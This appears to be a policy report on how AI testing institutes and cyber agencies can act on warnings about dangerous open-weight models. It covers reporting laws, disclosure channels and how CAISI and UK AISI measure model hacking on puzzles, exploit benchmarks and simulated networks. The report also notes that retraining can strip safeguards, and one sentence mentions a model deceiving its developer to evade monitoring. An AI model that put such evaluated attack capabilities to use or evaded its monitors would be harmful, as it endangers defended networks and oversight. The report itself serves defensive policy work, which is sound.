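# What AI Safety Institutes, CISA and National CERTs Can Do With Warnings About Dangerous Open-Weight Models

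## What the agencies are and why released weights change the response

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Some of these models may help people do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens. AI institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test what models can do. Cybersecurity agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that most countries run, warn the people who defend networks. Nobody can take a model back once its weights are public, so a finding that it helps attackers is useful mainly if it reaches defenders, such as hospital IT staff, software maintainers, companies that make DNA to order and health agencies.

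### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, often many billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the parameters with which a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights file effectively has the model. Training may have been very expensive, but running the model takes only the file and enough computing power, which a user can own or rent.

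A developer that keeps the weights file to itself can offer a hosted model, which customers use by sending requests to the developer's servers through a website or programming interface. After launch, the developer can still watch for suspicious requests, put a filter in front of the model, close an account, retrain the model or switch it off. If a tester shows that the model will help write ransomware, the developer can add a filter the next day, and customers can't opt out of it.

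With downloaded weights, none of this works. Requests never reach the developer, so the developer can't monitor them. The developer can release a corrected version, but a user with bad intentions can ignore it. A website that hosts the weights can delete them, which may slow the spread a little, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that other people modify and redistribute these models in many stages, often across borders, and that their spread and use are hard to track. This matters a lot for warnings, because an agency that learns of a dangerous model usually can't find out who has it.

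Users can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model, and a person running the model on their own machine can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. Further training can undo these, or add harmful abilities that the original lacked. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a priority, along with testing before release how much harm deliberate retraining could do. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, on the grounds that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

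Carefully worded prompts can get harmful answers out of hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Open weights also have real benefits, since researchers and companies without large budgets, including defenders, can study and adapt them. Open models still trail the best closed ones, though by less than they once did. The important difference for this report is what people can do after they discover a problem.

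There is sometimes a short interval between a model's release and the publication of its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and made the weights public separately, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Until a developer publishes the weights, it can still delay or cancel their release. The US government has tried to use the time before release through a voluntary review of certain advanced models, based on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Once the weights are public, a warning can no longer prevent their release, so agencies have to respond to it in other ways.

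### Uplift

How dangerous a model is depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that answers difficult chemistry questions may provide very little uplift if the same person would have found the answers with a search engine.

Researchers measure this with human uplift studies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that such studies measure whether an AI system meaningfully improves a user's ability to carry out a task, compared with a "status quo" such as internet search. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat these studies as randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers get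 the model and which get only the ordinary tools, so a difference in results should come from the model rather than from differences between the volunteers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 beginners succeed at a task with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 succeed when they also have the new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. But suppose 28 of the 100 would have succeeded with an older open-weight model that is already on thousands of computers. Against that baseline, the new release adds two points. Both figures are correct, but they would justify very different warnings. The baseline also changes over time, because a dangerous model that has been public for a year is part of what attackers already have when the next one is released.

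Governments have not settled how to measure uplift. The International Network's guide covers only tests that software can grade automatically and leaves out uplift studies. CAISI issued a draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. For now, a defender who reads that a model gives attackers "significant uplift" should ask what the testers compared the model with.

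### The agencies

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It mainly tests models. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and checks them for hidden backdoors. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the centre, none of which is to warn hospitals, software maintainers or the public. The closest is to coordinate with other departments, including Homeland Security, on evaluations.

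The centre is also small and unsettled. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The worry about suppression has some basis, because by August Congress was asking why the centre had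 stopped publishing its test reports. The centre does not seem to have stopped entirely, though, since NIST's list of its news includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out only in mid-August.

UK AISI is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Like CAISI, it mainly tests advanced models, and the two have run joint tests since 2024. It also published the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

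CISA is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in November 2018 from an existing directorate. It protects federal civilian networks and advises the companies and local authorities that run critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. It mainly warns defenders, through alerts, technical advisories and a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It can give orders only to federal civilian agencies.

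The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does similar work in Britain. It opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and took over the work of the earlier national team, CERT-UK. It receives reports of serious attacks, helps victims and publishes warnings and advice. Because it is part of an intelligence agency, it may learn of a threat early, but it cannot always publish what it knows.

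Most other countries have a national CERT, also called a CSIRT (computer security incident response team). The first CERT started at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm knocked out a noticeable part of the early internet. Today some national teams sit in a ministry, some in an intelligence agency, and Japan's JPCERT/CC is independent of government. EU law requires every member state to have at least one CSIRT. National teams receive reports, warn those affected and exchange information with one another, but they were not set up to test AI models.

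In the United States, one formal link between the agencies that test AI models and those that issue warnings is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI's predecessor formed it in November 2024, and by May 2026 NIST counted more than ten participating agencies, including Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce exists for testing, and shared testing does not by itself produce warnings that defenders can read. Warnings about biological findings also have to reach health agencies and DNA synthesis firms, because a network security team can do little about a pathogen.

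### The changes of name

Two of these agencies changed names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce presented this as a change of direction, and Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Testing of models for dangerous capabilities continued.

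The latest name change began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gives SI the legal definition that AI already had, so "SI-driven uplift" in a NIST title means uplift from ordinary AI models. By 12 October Reuters was using the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Usage is still mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in early December, and the centre's own page has "CAISSI" at the top and "CAISI Assessment" further down. This report uses CAISI throughout because most of the relevant documents carry the older name.

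### Three kinds of report

A vulnerability report describes one flaw in one product. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation that its logging tool Log4j, part of an enormous number of other programs, could let a stranger run commands on a server. Apache published a fix in December. Organisations took a long time to find every copy, but they knew what to look for and what to do when they found it.

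An incident report describes harm or a security breach that has already happened. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers across the National Health Service and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Reports from the first victims of such an attack can show everyone else which files to look for and which connections to block.

A capability warning is a report that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. For instance, a tester might find that a newly released open-weight model can guide someone with little training through a hospital network break-in that previously required a specialist. CAISI's assessments of released models, such as those of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, could produce such a finding.

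Existing warning systems developed around flaws and incidents. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given publicly known flaws identifying numbers, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as the affected versions and severity. Defenders' software can check these entries against what is installed. CERTs ask victims what happened, when, and what traces the attacker left. A warning about a model's capabilities can provide almost none of this information. The model is not a faulty product on the defender's network, there may be no victim yet, and an attack prepared with the model's help may leave the same traces as any other.

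Part of a capability warning can be turned into reports that the older systems handle. If the model is good at finding software flaws, testers can use it to find them and report each one for repair. If criminals use it, incident reports will follow, though after the damage and often with no sign of which model was involved. The rest is a general warning that attacks of a certain kind are about to get easier for more people. The advice to network managers will often be the same as ever, to install updates quickly and limit who has access to what, but a warning can still change how soon they need to act and which systems they should deal with first.

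A capability warning has to get through five stages: report, test, decision, distribution and action. Someone who knows about the model, perhaps a researcher or a rival company, reports it to a government body. CAISI, UK AISI or another competent tester checks whether the claim is true and how much uplift the model gives. Officials then decide whether to issue a warning, who should receive it and how much detail to include, since a precise description can also help attackers. CISA, the NCSC or another national CERT distributes a cyber warning, while a biological one goes out through health and biosecurity channels. Finally, someone has to install an update, cut off a connection or turn down an order for DNA.

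## How a warning reaches a government agency

A warning about an open-weight model can come from the company that trained it, an outsider who downloaded it, or a government institute that tested it. No US federal law seems to require any of them to report a dangerous capability before someone has used it to cause harm. Some states and the European Union have reporting laws, but these mostly cover incidents, and the main federal channels handle software flaws and attacks. So a capability warning usually has to go through personal contacts or a channel built for another purpose.

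### The developer

A developer knows its model well and often learns of a problem before anyone else. It can tell whomever it likes, including CAISI.

Anthropic gave this kind of voluntary warning in spring 2026, about a model called Mythos. A draft blog post about the model leaked before the company had announced it, which Anthropic attributed to human error. According to Gold and Lyngaas's *Anthropic's next model could be a 'watershed moment' for cybersecurity*, Anthropic wrote in the draft that Mythos was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Axios reported that Anthropic was also privately warning government officials that Mythos could make large-scale cyberattacks possible. Meanwhile, the company gave certain organisations early access to the model so they could strengthen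 their systems.

Anthropic decided whom to warn about Mythos and when. The warnings were useful largely because it still controlled access to the model, so defenders could work with it before attackers could. A company that has already published its model's weights can't give defenders that head start. But a warning about a closed model may indicate what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Shlomo Kramer, who runs the security company Cato Networks, told CNN at the time that open Chinese models were "a few months behind" the leading American ones. Officials have to consider that a company benefits when people believe its product is powerful, which is one reason to test such claims independently.

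Developers of hosted models also see more of how their models are used. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Anthropic's own monitoring caught the attack, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A company that has released its model's weights has to rely on its own tests and on reports from outsiders.

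Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This could help when one member discovers an ability that the others' models are about to acquire. It is much less useful for warnings about released weights, because the agreement doesn't appear to oblige members to tell a government, and the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models are not members. Competition law may also make members cautious. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing cyber threat information would not normally be a problem, but model test results also reveal how rival products compare.

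### Whether the developer has to report

Suppose a company has published a model's weights. A few weeks later, its testers find that a moderately skilled attacker can use the model to break into hospital networks he could not have breached before. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done this yet.

Until January 2025, a federal reporting duty could have covered a finding like this. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department their safety test results, whether or not anyone had been harmed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and no federal duty has replaced it. Congress has passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CISA, but it concerns attacks that have already happened. The law's detailed rule missed its October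 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Three states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this mainly by harm that has occurred. It covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and death or injury resulting from tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The hospital finding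 fits none of these categories, so the developer would not have to report it.

The law also treats help with cyberattacks differently from help with biological weapons. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model need only give "expert-level assistance". A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, then, an attack in which a criminal directs the model falls outside the definition, unless the model also escapes its user's or developer's control. Such an attack might not be reportable even if it caused a billion dollars in damage. This is odd, because the Legislature wrote in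 its findings that incident reports should help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

California's other requirements for developers don't fill the gap. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, but a discovery made weeks later doesn't require them to publish another. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from their *internal* use of models, but these have little to do with weights that anyone can download.

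The answer would be the same under New York and Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says New York defines catastrophic risk as California does. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's wording on incidents, which also includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical and summarizes its cyber part as an "unsupervised cyberattack". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the reporting period in Illinois starts when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer doesn't need to be certain,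 but there still has to be an incident.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a report. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, meaning events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital finding is not such an incident, but companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that requires more. A company that signs the Code must give the European AI Office, part of the Commission, a report on each such model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. If the company later has reasonable grounds to think that this explanation no longer holds, for instance because its earlier tests were inaccurate, it must update the report and send the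 new version within five business days of confirming it. Large-scale cyberattacks are among the risks the company must assess, so a finding that the model can help attackers break into hospital networks could well require an update.

But the Code is voluntary, and Meta, which has released several well-known open-weight models, refused to sign it. The Act still requires companies that haven't signed to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can now enforce this with fines, but the Code's deadlines don't apply to these companies.

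| Law | Deadline for incidents | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Attorney general, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; in 24-hour cases, a suitable law enforcement or safety agency | 1 January 2027 |
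| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |

Many open-weight models are probably too small to fall under these laws. California's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 belongs in its top category. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a widely used Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the California threshold and a third of the European one. Newer models may be larger, but smaller models can also be dangerous. California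 only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models, and the Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that these models may eventually need their own law.

A state that receives a report doesn't have to tell CAISI or CISA. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services *may* share reports with the federal government. New York and Illinois built similar systems, and neither seems to require its office to pass reports on. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's office will be able to accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so one report might eventually serve both governments. In Europe, the AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to alert an American agency.

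### What protects a voluntary report

A company that doesn't have to report may still want to, but its lawyers will ask whether someone could sue it for reporting. In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed because companies were keeping information about threats to themselves. CNAS recounts that in May 2000, an information-sharing group for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did and didn't directly alert the relevant agencies.

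The 2015 law shields private parties from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share certain cyber threat information, and exempts that information from public disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The sender must remove personal information first. According to CNAS, regulators also can't use the material against the company that shared it, and the protection from lawsuits is strongest for reports sent through designated Homeland Security channels.

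All this depends on whether a finding counts as a "cyber threat indicator". A related category, "defensive measures", covers countermeasures. The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) lists several kinds of indicator, including a security vulnerability and "a method of defeating a security control or exploitation of a security vulnerability". Much of the evidence in the hospital case would qualify. If the model discovered an unknown flaw in a login system, both the flaw and the technique the model used to get past the login are indicators.

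The general conclusion, that this model lets moderately skilled people carry out such attacks, is harder to fit into the list. The list ends with a catch-all, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but the Code defines a threat as an *action* on or through an information system that may lead to unauthorised harm. An ability that nobody has used is not such an action, and neither, in any ordinary sense, is publishing weights. The model's name and abilities would be much easier to describe as attributes of a threat if investigators had already caught a gang using it. So the law probably protects the technical evidence, but it is unclear whether it protects the conclusion, which is the actual warning. A careful sender might put both in the same report and hope that the protection covers all of it. The law would not normally protect a finding that a model helps people make pathogens,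 because its definitions concern information systems.

CNAS found that companies also can't tell which AI issues the 2015 law covers, and that Homeland Security's guidance, last updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that uncertainty over liability is a major reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, advises companies to check whether the law covers what they plan to share and, if they are unsure, to seek other protection, such as in contracts.

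The law may also be about to expire. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. As of 5 December 2026 it is in force, but only until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The House version of the bill would do so. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal also bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

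It isn't clear how much damage another lapse would do. One congressional staffer guessed that expiry could cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. The CNAS article, co-written by Michael Daniel, who runs an industry sharing group called the Cyber Threat Alliance, predicted a sharp decline. But in October Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change without a long-term extension. The law had been in force for most of that time, though, so his remark is better evidence of the effect of uncertainty than of the effect of a long lapse. New types of sharing, such as capability warnings, may suffer more than established ones because nobody is in the habit of doing them.

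### The outside researcher

Outside researchers have no duty to tell anyone what they find. They also don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, since they can download the weights and run them on their own computers. That removes some of the legal risk, provided they attack only machines they own or have permission to attack. Evaluators who work under contract may have signed confidentiality agreements. Some tests are legally risky for anyone, because proving that a model can help make an illegal substance may require making it.

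A researcher can tell the developer, but the developer can't recall a model it has released. Whom to tell in government is much less obvious. For software flaws, CISA takes conventional reports through a platform called VINCE, and Gold Eagle takes reports of flaws that AI has found. Wiley points out that reports of active attacks should go through the existing incident channels instead. California has a mechanism for the public to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois must set up their own. The forms have fields for the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, which a researcher with only a test result can't fill in. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public.

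None of these is an address for capability warnings, and no federal agency appears to publish one. CAISI is the obvious place to try, since it is the administration's main contact for the leading AI companies. A researcher who doesn't know anyone there may give up, or may publish the finding, which informs attackers at the same time as defenders.

Developers' employees have somewhat better protection in California. Under SB 53, a company may not prevent certain staff, broadly those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, from going to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. No harm has to have occurred, so an employee can report a danger before the company would have to. But the protection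 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it may not cover someone who reports that a model helps human hackers. That employee might still be protected if the company has also broken SB 53, because the law separately protects reports of violations. In Europe, the AI Office opened a confidential online reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model's provider.

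### An institute that finds the capability itself

CAISI and UK AISI can download a released model without an agreement with the developer, so they should be freer to discuss what they find than when a company lends them an unreleased model on agreed terms. They can report their findings to the developer, each other and the rest of their own governments. CAISI can reach other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and UK AISI can approach the NCSC directly.

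Neither seems to have a legal duty to do so. But the 2015 law requires federal agencies that hold cyber threat information to have procedures for sharing it, in classified and unclassified forms, within government and outside it. That should help with flaws and attack techniques, but the broader finding may fall outside the law's definition of such information, just as it may when a company reports it.

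Officials need permission to release their findings more than they need protection from lawsuits. A finding that draws on secret intelligence may be classified, in which case a hospital can't read it until someone prepares a version without the secrets. Superiors can also delay a report or decide not to publish it, which is a realistic worry given Congress's questions about CAISI's missing test reports.

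### A proposal for a single channel

In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and elsewhere proposed a process called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. They based it loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. *Finders*, such as developers, outside evaluators and government testers, would report dangerous capabilities to a single *coordinator*. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to *defenders*, including government agencies, AI companies and DNA synthesis firms. Defenders would be told before the public, to give them as much time as possible to respond.

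The researchers were responding to gaps in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. There was no agreement on which capabilities were dangerous or how to test for them. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets if they reported, employees had no whistleblower protection, and independent finders didn't know where to go. The Commerce Department bureau that collected reports under Executive Order 14110 was in no position to share them widely. It was also often unclear which agency was responsible for defending against a given danger, especially a new one such as AI systems that act on their own.

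Under the proposal, a report would identify the developer or evaluator, the model, and how sensitive the information is. It would describe in full the tests and their results, the protective measures in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It would omit the model's design, training data and training methods, because the coordinator wouldn't need these details and they would be valuable to thieves.

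The researchers considered four agencies to host the coordinator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, was already collecting reports. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had the expertise and wasn't a regulator, so companies might be more open with it. CISA had long shared threat information with private companies, and the Department of Energy had secure laboratories for classified tests. A non-governmental coordinator was the fallback. The researchers estimated that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is a small sum for a government, but not far below CAISI's entire budget of $10 million.

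Their cyber scenario shows how the process should work. Partway through training, a company discovers that its new model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. It tells the coordinator, who informs CISA. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws across several sectors so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and uses it to attack, with very little effect.

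The researchers wrote that the process can succeed only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. In the scenario, the company still controls the weights. Once weights are public, anyone can get the model, and defenders have only until attackers notice what it can do. That could be months if the ability takes skill to bring out, or almost no time if it is obvious. A single channel would save the days a finder might otherwise spend looking for the right official, but it couldn't give defenders the year of preparation they have in the scenario.

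Governments and companies have since carried out parts of the proposal. Companies now do more to turn dangerous capabilities to defensive use, as Anthropic did when it gave some organisations early access to Mythos. California requires each frontier developer to publish a way to contact it, and requires the large ones to explain how they respond to critical safety incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers. The TRAINS Taskforce resembles the interagency working groups the researchers wanted, but it doesn't organise a defence. Congress has not created a coordinator. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, has roughly the right structure, but it handles software flaws. The reporting duty that the researchers hoped Congress would strengthen ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

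They also wanted a common scale for deciding how urgent a report is, like the one CISA uses to sort software flaws into those to watch and those to act on. Such a scale would require agreement on how to measure a capability. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

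## How CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test a released model

CAISI and UK AISI test a model's hacking ability by giving it longer and longer tasks, from short puzzles to a break-in across a simulated company network. Hacking ability has no accepted scale, so they mostly report roughly how many months a new open-weight model is behind the best closed models. In 2026 the institutes tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. All five come from Chinese companies, and each was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out.

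### Running the model

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers that it controlled. CAISI warns that results could differ on Z.ai's hosted service, especially on refusals, because that service may have filters or settings that are missing when people run the weights themselves.

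It ran a compressed version of the model that stores each parameter in one byte, because Z.ai seems to offer the same version to its customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores. This is a useful check because a model can look weak when the tester has set it up badly.

Very large models are hard to host. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires about 20 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so three of these chips could hold its weights at the same precision.

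A language model only produces text, so to let it attack something, testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes, shows it the output, and repeats. CAISI used a simple scaffold from Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI built. Testers also choose the model's tools. In UK AISI's December tests, the models had Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, but no internet connection (Faisal 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

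The testers then set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For its puzzle tests, CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, new or reread, adds another 0.02. A model that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and rereads its notes until its total input reaches 10 million has used 100,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 415,000 weighted tokens.

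A test that gives every model the same number of tokens doesn't measure an important advantage of cheap models. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW, quoted in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), says that people can afford to give these models more time, and that they then "leapfrog the big frontier model". In UK AISI's tests, a full-length network attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

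Finally, the testers ask developers of closed models for versions without the usual external filters, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of skill. The comparisons therefore reflect what the closed models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get out of them.

### Short tasks and exploits

UK AISI's shortest tests are 70 tasks that each measure a specific skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

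CAISI uses a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a program to retrieve hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of them, compared with 66 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI estimated the model's score at about 32 percent, based on a subset of the puzzles.

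Puzzles of this kind have a known solution, and a model can be good at many of them without being able to carry out a whole attack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is a little closer to real work. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. It must then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and make it as powerful as it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all the flaws. The early milestones include crashing V8, and the last is running any code the attacker likes, which can amount to taking over the machine.

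In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent on this benchmark. The model didn't reach the last milestone for any of the 41 flaws, so the score is not the share of its attacks that worked. The best closed models reached that milestone for 20 flaws on average. Their average score was 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

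Scores also vary somewhat between assessments of the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint assessment about two weeks later, perhaps because the setup changed. Differences of a few points between models probably shouldn't affect decisions.

ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and the patch, so it doesn't test whether the model can find unknown flaws. But attackers often start from a published patch, since many users take a while to install it. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October test in which Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That is far more than the institutes spend on a single task, which suggests that tests on their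 budgets may miss some of what a determined attacker could do.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers with weaknesses that an attacker can use one after another. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

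Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best publicly available closed models had done so six and seven times. The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

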